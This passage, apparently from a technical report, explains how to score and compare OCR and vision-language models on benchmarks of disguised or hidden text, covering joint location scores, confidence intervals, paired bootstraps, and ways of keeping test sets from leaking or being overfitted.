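GPT-5.6 Sol locates text better than any other model in the table, including ArmorOCR, but reads less of it. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, box overlap more than doubled while average accuracy stayed about the same. However, GPT-5.1 read 25 of the 100 examples in which symbols, dots or lines form the letters, and GPT-5.6 Sol read only 5. Larger models are not always more accurate. Within the Qwen3.5 series, accuracy fell from 30.1% for the 35B model to 19.5% for the 397B model.

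Later models have done badly on a similar test. Peng and colleagues collected 1,076 images with hidden text from a working content-moderation system. They scored the answers by average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), which gives partial credit for close answers but, in its usual form, none when less than half the text matches. People scored 98.6 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. These scores can't be compared with AdvSpot's percentages, but nothing in them suggests that newer general models have solved the problem. Peng and colleagues' own model, trained on synthetic hidden text, scored 88.6.

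Shrinking each image to 40 by 40 pixels raised Gemini's score to 44.9 and lowered Claude's to 11.1, which reversed their order. A report should therefore state the image size and any preprocessing.

### Requiring the right location

A model can give the right answer without reading the disguised text, for example by guessing from context. To make this less likely, Cao and colleagues also report a joint score, which requires the right answer and a box that overlaps the correct one by at least 50%. The table compares nine models on this score, on ordinary AdvSpot accuracy and on two other hard sets. (SmuggleBench has its own scoring measure.)

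| Model | AdvOCR | SmuggleBench | AdvSpot accuracy | AdvSpot joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmorOCR | 56.0 | 17.1 | 57.1 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 | 18.4 | 45.2 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 28.0 | 14.6 | 38.3 | 28.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38.0 | 16.4 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.0 | 16.1 | 35.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23.0 | 14.8 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26.0 | 14.3 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
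| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.0 | 13.3 | 29.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.0 | 7.2 | 26.5 | 6.7 |

GLM-5.3-Flash falls from fourth place on accuracy to eighth on the joint score, while Qwen3-VL-30B rises from sixth to a tie for third. The two models give almost the same number of correct answers, but Qwen also gets the location right for 83% of its correct answers, compared with 45% for GLM.

The test requires coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and a model trained on another format may read the text correctly but report its position incorrectly. A wrong box therefore does not prove that the model guessed. If the system only has to return text, ordinary accuracy matters more. The joint score is more useful when the location matters, such as when software has to cover up the text it finds.

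ArmorOCR's rank also changes between sets, as GLM's and Gemini 3 Flash's do. It comes first on AdvOCR and AdvSpot but second to Gemini on SmuggleBench. Cao and colleagues conclude that the sets capture different aspects of performance. This is plausible, but AdvOCR has only 100 questions, so GLM's 8-point lead over Gemini on that set could be due to chance. Results are more consistent for GPT-5.1, which comes last on all three sets, and for ArmorOCR, which leads by a wide margin on two.

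### A score belongs to the set as well as the model

Qwen3-VL-8B read 74% of the pattern overlays in the matched pairs but 4% of those with new patterns. On AdvSpot's 30 examples, it read 26.7%. These gaps are much too large to be chance, so the claim "Qwen3-VL-8B reads 74% of pattern overlays" is misleading unless it names the collection.

Different versions of one set can also give different results. An earlier abstract by Cao and colleagues lists 390 images in AdvSpot, compared with 383 in the later paper. inclusionAI's *ArmorOCR GGUF*, the download page for compressed copies of the model, lists earlier results for the original model. Its overall accuracy was 55.7%, close to the later 57.1%, but its accuracy on pattern overlays was 48.6%, compared with 66.7% later. It is unclear from the page whether the images, the model or both had changed. Compression made less difference, with the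 two compressed copies scoring 56.9% and 54.2% overall.

The later paper's scores for three Claude models seem to come from the earlier version of the set. For example, it gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 5.0% on text blended into AI-generated scenes. That score is impossible with the later version's 35 examples, because one right answer gives 2.9% and two give 5.7%. It equals 2 out of 40, and the earlier results for this type fit a total of 40. The table above therefore omits the Claude scores.

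Peng and colleagues report AdvOCR scores such as 3.7%, but a set of 100 questions can produce only whole percentages. All their AdvOCR scores are multiples of 1/27, so they apparently used only part of the set. Differences between their scores and those of Xu and colleagues may therefore come from the choice of questions rather than the models' ability.

### How much the score could vary by chance

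Even with a fixed set and rule, a score from a limited number of images is uncertain. If a system reads a share p of n images correctly, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For an AdvSpot type with 35 examples, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the interval runs from 33% to 67%. Across all 389 questions, a score of 25% has a margin of about 4 points. The 2-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is well within that margin.

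The formula fails near 0% and 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol read none of the 35 texts blended into AI-generated scenes, so the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The method used earlier for the nine failed attacks works better here and gives an upper limit of about 8% for the true rate.

When evaluators test two systems on the same images, they should compare the results image by image. Suppose Model A reads 50 of 100 images correctly and Model B reads 60. If B reads every image that A reads and 10 more, the 95% interval for its lead is about 4 to 16 points. With the same two accuracies, B could instead read 30 images that A misses and miss 20 that A reads. The interval would then run from about −4 to 24 points, and B may not be better at all.

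A paired bootstrap uses this information without a special formula. Cao and colleagues used it to compare ArmorOCR with its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B:

1. Draw 383 images at random from AdvSpot's 383, putting each image back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Score both models on the images drawn, including every question about each image, and record the difference in accuracy.
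3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the differences and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The remaining differences ran from 22.1 to 32.8 points, around an observed gain of 27.3. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of images would widen the interval to about 21 to 34 points. The paired interval holds only for AdvSpot's mix of images. It also leaves out variation between runs, which the evaluator can measure by running each model several times.

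Confidence intervals can also weaken a published finding. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* reports that InternVL3.5-14B keeps more of its accuracy in the worst condition than the larger 38B model. On documents, the 14B model's WCR score is 0.838 and the 38B model's is 0.794. But the 38B model's interval runs from 0.724 to 0.862, which includes the smaller model's score. A paired bootstrap of the difference would test the claim better.

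### A reporting checklist

- **Test set:** its name, version and date, the number of images and questions, and the number of each type. If the evaluator used only part of a set, say which part.
- **System:** the exact model version, any compression, the prompt, the image size, the preprocessing, the randomness setting and the number of runs.
- **Scoring rule:** how the evaluator normalized the text, what counted as a match, any limit on output length, and the judge model with its rate of agreement with people.
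- **Baselines:** scores on clean versions of the same images, from human readers, and with the image removed.
- **Outcomes:** separate counts of correct readings, wrong readings, blanks and refusals. For full pages, also the output length and whether the text was repeated or cut short.
- **Attack success:** the attack's objective, the separate measure used for the final score, and success at every threshold, next to random changes and repeated clean runs.
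- **Worst case:** accuracy under each attack, and the share of images that survived all of them.
- **Retention:** always with the accuracies behind it.
- **Location:** if the test asks for boxes, accuracy both with and without the location requirement, and the coordinate format.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval for each main score and a paired interval for each comparison.
- **Raw results:** the output for every image, so that others can apply a different rule. If the images must stay secret, an anonymous table showing which attacks defeated which image still lets readers compute worst-case accuracy.

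## Keeping the test set unseen after its first use

A score on a held-out hard set is weak evidence of how well a system reads new images if its developer has learned from the test. Evaluators can usually rule that out for the first system they test. Ruling it out gets harder with each later system, because people publish results, share images and make decisions based on the scores.

### How a hidden set stops being hidden

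Publishing a test set is the most obvious way to expose it. Cao and colleagues have released AdvSpot on GitHub, so other teams can use and check it. But anyone who collects web pages to train a model may now pick up the images along with their transcriptions, and the resulting model could reproduce memorized transcriptions. A set can also leak a few images at a time, for example when its makers print samples in a paper.

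Some test images are public before the test exists. Xu and colleagues took some of AdvOCR's images from well-known examples on the internet. Models' training data may include these images alongside captions that reveal the answer.

Testing a closed model means sending the images to the company that runs it. AdvOCR ran its candidate images through GPT-5 while the set was being built, so the provider received them before the benchmark was released. The contract determines whether a provider may store the images or train on them, but the evaluator usually cannot check whether it complies.

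A test set can also be too similar to the training data without sharing any images with it. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, compared medical test images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers, a common source of training data. In one test set, SLAKE, 19.8% of the images had an extremely close match when measured with one image-comparison model, and 4.2% when measured with another. When the researchers looked at all 20 images flagged under their strict rule, almost all the matches showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of different patients. Something similar could happen in OCR if two teams made their dot-pattern letters with the same free tool.

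Even if no image leaks, developers can learn from the scores.

### Choosing the best of twenty versions

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a system, and each would read 50% of all such images. On a test of 100 images, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer keeps the version with the highest score, that score will on average be:

p + c × √( p(1 − p) / n ) = 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.05 ≈ 59%

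Here p is the true accuracy, n is the number of images, and c is how many standard deviations above the average the best of 20 random scores typically is. The table shows the expected best score for other cases.

| Images in the test | Best of 5 versions | Best of 20 versions | Best of 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 59% | 63% |
| 400 | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 53% | 54% |
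| 10,000 | 51% | 51% | 51% |

These figures assume that the versions make independent errors. Versions of one model usually miss many of the same images, which brings their scores closer together. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, the best score among 20 versions tested on 100 images would average about 55%.

A second set removes the bias if the developer uses it only once. The developer chooses a version using the first 100 images and scores it on another 100, where it will average 50%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Using all 200 images for both choosing and scoring would give an average of about 57%. But if the developer dislikes the score on the second set and tries another version, that set has become a development set too.

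### AdvSpot as a development set

Cao and colleagues used AdvSpot for all their ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method to see how much it contributes. They mention no separate development set, and they report AdvSpot scores for 21 trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, including versions trained with alternative methods, versions with a component missing and repeat runs. They do not say whether any of these scores changed the final design, but the scores were the evidence for each design choice, so AdvSpot was a development set as well as the main test.

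Selecting a version that scored well by chance can explain only a small part of ArmorOCR's 27-point gain. Even if all 21 versions had been equally good, with independent errors, the best would have scored about 5 points too high on 389 questions. The run used in the main results tied for the best of the five repeat runs of the first training stage, but scored only 0.4 points above their average.

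Smaller differences are less reliable. For example, leaving out the reward for finding and reading all the text in an image lowered accuracy from 57.1% to 56.6%, a difference of two questions.

A more serious risk is that developers see which disguises a model fails on and add similar ones to its training data. A larger AdvSpot would not reveal this, because it would contain the same disguises. The large gains on AdvOCR and on unseen settings are better evidence of general improvement, although ArmorOCR gained little on SmuggleBench. The same training also raised the AdvOCR score of Qwen3.5-9B, a different base model, from 24% to 54%.

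The method therefore does not seem to depend on AdvSpot's particular images. Still, it would be safer to treat 57.1% as a development score until someone tests ArmorOCR on an unused test set with the same mix of disguises.

### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how misleading repeated use of a test set can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They then used the test examples to help choose 500 features, built a classifier from them and scored it on the same examples, where it appeared to be more than 63% accurate. The score was inflated, despite the large test set, because they had used that set to evaluate thousands of features.

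Their remedy is a reusable holdout, a test set that developers can query only through a program called Thresholdout:

1. The evaluator sets a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget for the number of times the program may reveal a test score.
2. The developer submits a model, and the program computes its accuracy on the training set and on the hidden set.
3. If the two differ by less than the threshold, plus or minus some random noise, the program returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the model has not overfitted by much.
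4. Otherwise, the program returns the hidden-set accuracy with noise added and deducts one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, this kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the truth.

The method does not suit hard OCR sets well. Their images are meant to differ from the training images, so most submissions would exceed the threshold and use up the budget. An evaluator could avoid this by replacing the training set with a public development set that has the same mix of images as the hidden set, since the mathematical guarantee does not depend on where the first estimate comes from.

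The required test set size is a bigger obstacle. For 20 submissions, a budget of one and an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.1 million examples. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these values for direct use, and their experiment worked with far fewer examples, but the theorem does not guarantee this accuracy for a set of 400 images.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, offer a simpler method for competitions, where developers mainly want to know whether they have beaten their previous best:

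1. The server stores each developer's best published score and the result on every test example.
2. It scores a new submission and compares it with the stored one, example by example.
3. It calculates s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of examples.
4. If the new submission leads by more than this amount, the server publishes its score. Otherwise, it shows the old score again.

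Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with an attack that submits random answers, keeps those that happen to score well and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard based on 4,000 labels, the combined answers scored better and better as the number of submissions grew, although they were no better than chance on another 8,000 labels. The Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo competition run by the contest site Kaggle, the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, but those submissions showed little overfitting to begin with.

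The Ladder cannot make a small test precise. In the example with 20 versions and 100 images, a new version would have to lead by about 7 points to get a new score. If the first version scored 50%, there would still be a roughly 70% chance that one of the other 19 led by that much through luck.

Developers can also get around the limits by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so limits should apply to organizations.

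### Private test servers

Blum and Hardt describe how Kaggle protects its test sets. It limits how often people may submit and splits the test set into one part for the public leaderboard and another for the final ranking. In the photo competition, these parts had 3,600 and 8,400 examples. Participants receive all the test inputs but not the labels.

For OCR, the server has to keep the images private as well as the labels, because anyone who has the images can read them and type out the answers. Developers must therefore submit the system itself. If they provide the weights, the evaluator can run the model offline without sharing the images. Testing a closed model requires sending the images to its provider, and the evaluator should count them as seen from then on.

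### The ImageNet replication

By 2019, researchers had been scoring image classifiers on the same test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this reuse had made the scores misleading. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, including the photo sources and the instructions for labelers. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

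They split the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S and L_S′ are a model's error on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ are its error on all images of the old and new kinds. The gap between L_S and L_D comes from tuning models to the old test set, the gap between L_D and L_D′ comes from the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of image, and the gap between L_D′ and L_S′ comes from chance.

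The better and generally newer models lost less accuracy. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had more past scores to learn from. On ImageNet, accuracy on the new set was about 1.11 times accuracy on the old set minus 20.2 points, so a 10-point lead on the old set became an 11-point lead on the new one. The models' ranking hardly changed. When the researchers used only the easiest of their new images, the models scored almost as well as they had on the old set. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse had probably done little damage.

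This is good evidence that a ranking can remain valid after years of repeated testing, but hard OCR sets are more vulnerable. Both of the original test sets had at least 10,000 images, while AdvOCR has 100 questions. The study also examined learning from test scores, so it provides little evidence about models trained on the test images.

If the makers of the two original benchmarks had split their images at random and kept half hidden, Recht and colleagues could have measured the effect of tuning directly. They knew of no such hidden half for either benchmark. The makers of a new OCR test set can still hold back a random half of their images.

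### Looking for leaks

If the training data is available, the evaluator can search it for test images. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, explains why searching by image or text alone is misleading. The same picture often appears in several datasets with different questions, and a stock question such as "What is the title of this chart?" goes with thousands of unrelated pictures. The company therefore removes a training example only if both of these hold:

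- Its image has a similarity of at least 0.95 to a test image, on a scale where identical images score 1.
- Its text contains at least 80% of the four-word sequences in a test question and its answer.

The search flagged 0.19% of the training examples as matches across 62 tests, and 0.011% as matches for OCRBench v2. With roughly 10 million training examples, 0.011% is about 1,100, and OCRBench v2 has 10,000 questions. If each flagged example matched a different question, 11% of the benchmark would have leaked. The true figure may be lower, because the search is designed to flag too much rather than too little. A report should therefore give the share of test questions that have a match, as well as the share of training examples.

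The text rule also needs changing for OCR. Suppose a test question is "What word is on the sign above the door?" and a training example with the same picture has the prompt "Transcribe the sign." The answers are identical, but the texts share no four-word sequence, so the search would keep the example. It is safer to remove any training example that has a matching image and contains the test answer. As DatologyAI acknowledges, searching the image data will not find what a model's language component memorized in earlier training.

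An evaluator who can't see the training data has to look for signs of leakage in the model's behavior. Public test sets usually have a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may predict the questions better in that order than in a random one. Xu, Wu and Ryu found this effect in all five recent models they tested on a public copy of the medical benchmark OmniMedVQA. BLIP-2, an older model unlikely to have trained on medical tests, did not show it.

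The comparison with an older model, BLIP-2, was essential. On another benchmark, BLIP-2 showed the same order effect as a newer model, so the effect probably came from the order of the questions. Two other popular leak detectors also flagged BLIP-2, and the researchers advise against relying on either alone. All three methods need the model's probability for each token, which closed services often do not provide.

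*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) proposes altering the image and text of a test item together. An OCR evaluator could do this by keeping each image's disguise but replacing the word with a new one of similar length. If people read both versions equally well but a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, the model has probably memorized some of the originals. This check needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models.

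### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret set with limited submissions | Scraping; learning from many scores | Images sent to a closed model's provider; multiple accounts |
| Separate development and final sets | Reporting a score inflated by selection | Leaks of the final images; repeated use of the final set |
| Duplicate search by image and text | Credit for memorized images | New images that use a familiar trick; secret training data |
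| Fresh images from a sealed generator | Memorizing particular images | Learning the generator's style; choosing the luckiest version |
| Dated retirement | Leaks that build up over time | Leaks before the date; comparisons between old and new sets |

A sealed generator is a program, hidden from developers, that makes new test images for each evaluation. Even with one, the version that scores best may just have been lucky. If 20 versions with a true accuracy of 50% each take a different new test of 100 images, the best score will average 59%, so the top-scoring version needs to be tested again on new images.

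Retiring a test set makes progress harder to track, because even a careful replacement may be harder or easier than the original, as happened with ImageNet. Before switching, the evaluator should run several systems on both sets so that readers can distinguish a change in the images from a change in the models.

For most teams, separate development and final sets are the best place to start, because they need no special software or access to anyone's training data. A team with 800 images could split them at random into two sets of 400, use the first freely, and score each release once on the second. At 50% accuracy, the final score would have a margin of error of about 5 points. A development score well above the final one would be a sign of overfitting.

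### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot check the labels or readability of images they cannot see. The audit that corrected OCRBench v2 was possible only because the benchmark was public. In a secret set, similar errors could lower every score for years without anyone outside noticing.

The evaluator can let outsiders check some of the labels by publishing a random sample of the images, with their labels and the answers that human readers gave, and then dropping those images from the test. But if outsiders find no errors in a sample of only 50 images, up to about 6% of the remaining labels could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. An independent reviewer could check the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

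After retiring the test set, the evaluator can publish all of it. To prove that the files haven't changed, the evaluator can post a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the files) before the first test. Anyone can then recompute the hash from the released files and, if it matches, check the images and labels behind the earlier scores.
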